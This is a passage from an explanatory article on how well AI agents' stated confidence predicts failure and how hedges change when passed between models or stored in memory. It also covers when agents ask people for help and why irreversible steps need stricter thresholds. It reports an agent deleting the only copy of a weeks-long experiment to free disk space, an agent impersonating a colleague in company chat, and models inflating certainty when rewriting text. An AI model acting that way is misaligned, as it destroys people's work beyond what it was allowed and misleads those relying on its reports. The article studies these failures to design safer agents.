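A drop in Claude's confidence during a run didn't help predict failure either. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped many runs that went on to succeed.

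The bug search reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but only by lowering its estimates for good and bad patches alike. A standard numerical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, although again the difference could be due to chance.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same overconfidence in research agents, but the agents' stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones much better at the end. They ran five open-weight models on hard web searches and expert questions and asked for a confidence rating at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. No signal they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, whereas stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last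 step.

Early confidence fails, possibly because agents keep changing direction. On one set of web searches, 87% of runs contained an explicit change such as "let me try a different approach", with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in an abandoned line of search is weak evidence about the answer the agent eventually finds.

The final AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than Kaddour and colleagues' 0.51 to 0.58, probably because a research agent has usually either found a page that fits the clues by the end or failed to find one, while the code reviewers could read a patch but not run it. In Li and colleagues' additional test on command-line tasks, where agents could run commands and see the output, the final AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87. Confidence halfway through was also more useful there, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

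### Captures in hidden-piece chess

An agent's average confidence may also differ from its confidence in the cases where it acts. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested this with a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

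In 62 captures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had put the probability that the captured piece was royal at 50% or more. It was right in 1 of them (none of 22 in a first batch of games and 1 of 40 in a second). Other models did better, though on much smaller samples. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 (4 of 10 when it could write longer responses) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

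The result doesn't show that 61 of the captures were bad moves, since taking an ordinary piece is often good chess. It also doesn't show that the model captured those pieces because of its belief. When it had named at least two possible royal pieces, 74% of the pieces it captured were not on its list. The sample also overrepresents wrong beliefs, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal.

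The task may even have been impossible. Once royal status could move, no predictor that Joshi tested reliably beat guessing evenly among the opponent's pieces, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The model's failure to find the piece is therefore understandable, but its confidence was still too high, because a calibrated player with ten pieces left and no useful evidence would give each piece about 10%. If an agent were this confident in its guesses about files, those guesses would pass a confidence check.

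### When one model acts on another's "likely"

Suppose the cleaning agent now reports that a folder is "likely unused" to a second model, which decides whether to delete it. When the agent says "likely," it is right 62% of the time. The second model reads the word as 80%, which is close to how large models generally read it. The stakes are the same as Ana and Ben's, with 1 point gained for a correct deletion and 3 lost for a wrong one, so the threshold for deleting is 75%.

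The second model compares 80% with 75% and deletes. At 80%, deleting would gain 0.2 points on average. At the actual rate of 62%, the average is 0.62 − 0.38 × 3 = −0.52 points, so 100 such reports lose 52 points instead of gaining 20. Each model can still pass a test on its own, because the second interprets "likely" sensibly and applies the rule correctly, and the first might use the word consistently.

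To prevent this, the report should include the sender's measured 62%, or at least the sender's name and original hedge so that the receiver can look up the rate. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adds a probability to each report between agents, and warns that a miscalibrated probability can systematically bias the next agent's decisions. An uncorrected "80%" from the first model would mislead the receiver as much as its "likely".

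A hand-off may contain no hedge. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a near-tie between two options and a confident choice can produce the same command. The component that receives the command can't tell how uncertain the choice was. They report that attaching an uncertainty signal made the receiving model less overconfident for every model they tested. They also propose passing on part of the sender's internal state, which requires access to the internals of both models.

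### Do hedges survive being passed on?

Models often change how certain a sentence sounds, even when asked only to rephrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Certainty changed in 30% to 49% of outputs on average, depending on the model, and in up to 75% when the model rewrote findings as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

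Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Prompts that asked models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The percentages are rough because another model judged the changes, and even people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

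Summaries can drop hedges too. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese video transcripts dropped conversational hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones.

Certainty doesn't always rise, however. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes chains of 100 agents that each passed a text to the next. Ten texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and all drifted towards about 4.4, so the hedged texts became bolder and the bold ones more cautious. For a program that acts on hedges, this is as bad as inflated certainty, because a guess and a near-certainty end up worded similarly.

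Memory notes can do the most harm because an agent may rely on them long after the conversation. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that condense conversations into stored facts. In one test, somebody mentioned that Alice had become an administrator. She later lost that role, but this never came up in the conversations the memory covered. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent that controlled access then wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other.

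When a note in the agents' memory listed Alice's clearance as "admin", all five models approved every request that an administrator could make. When the note listed her as "probably" an admin, two models approved none and the other three approved fewer. Telling the agents not to trust the memory made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was right. The three models given a reliable staff directory to check made the correct decision every time. These were small, artificial tests by one researcher, but they suggest that a memory should store the original hedge and that an important decision shouldn't rest on one note.

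Even when the doubt survives, agents may not use it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

### Asking a person

KnowNo, a 2023 robot planning system by Ren and colleagues, made asking for help part of the robot's decision rule. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. The system then uses conformal prediction, calibrated on past cases, to keep only the options that are plausible enough. The robot acts if one option is left and asks a person to choose if there are several. For example, a robot that sees a metal bowl and a plastic one should ask which to use when told to put "the bowl" in the microwave.

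For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each past plan by the correct step that the model found least probable. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, whereas the risk of failure would add up over 20 steps that were each 95% safe. The guarantee still assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones and that the person answers correctly.

A successor, *Explore until Confident*, uses the method to decide when a robot has looked around enough to answer a question about its surroundings. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the messages that robots send each other while exploring together.

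Asking too often can cancel out the benefit of a task. If a finished clean-up is worth 1 point and each interruption subtracts 0.05, an agent that asks before each of 20 steps produces no net gain. People who get that many requests may also start approving them without reading, and so stop catching errors.

In Li and colleagues' results, an agent that asked for help whenever its confidence halfway through a run was below 90% would catch 96% of the runs that were going to fail. But it would interrupt roughly 93% of all runs, so its owner might as well check every run. At the end of a run, a cut-off of 80% caught only 46% of failures, but 95% of its warnings were correct.

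On their own, agents ask questions far too rarely. Wan and colleagues gave agents one tool for asking a question and another for reporting that they were blocked. On the 20-subtask chains that at least one model passed, agents used either tool in only 7 of 219 failed runs. This is partly excusable, since all the information they needed was available. But on the chains that no model passed, agents used neither tool in any of the 190 failed runs.

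A question also has to reach the right person. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location over the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An agent that asks for help therefore needs a time limit and a safe default, such as leaving the folder alone.

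### Why irreversible steps need their own thresholds

For research agents, Li and colleagues recommend letting the run finish and starting again if the final confidence is low. This worked better than intervening partway, at a similar cost. Restarting works here because web searches leave nothing to undo. The same approach would not prevent a mistaken deletion in the middle of a run, because the most useful confidence rating comes only at the end.

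The final result may not reveal the damage either. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The build succeeded, and the test counted the task as solved.

A single confidence threshold for the whole task can't handle both reversible and irreversible steps. Suppose a correct action gains 1 point, wrongly archiving a folder loses 0.1 points because somebody can move it back, and wrongly deleting it for good loses 100. The agent should then archive a folder if it is more than about 9% confident that this is correct, but delete one only if it is more than about 99% confident. If it used 99% for everything, it would ask about nearly every harmless move, and if it used 9%, it would delete folders that were probably in use.

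If a run includes several irreversible steps and the owner wants to limit the chance of any mistake, each step needs an even stricter standard. To keep the chance that any of 20 deletions is wrong below 5%, each deletion has to be right about 99.74% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Few hedges will have a long enough record to show this, so it is usually easier to make the step reversible, for example by archiving the folder for a month before deleting it.

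Restoring an agent's memory and plans to an earlier point is often not enough to undo a step. It would have been enough in only 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs. Retrying can also do harm. In a benchmark they cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message repeated the original action in 53% of trials, which for a payment would mean paying twice.

By the time the agent reaches a permanent deletion, it may be working from a summary in which "not checked" has become "verified". The last check should therefore use the original access records instead of the agent's notes about them.
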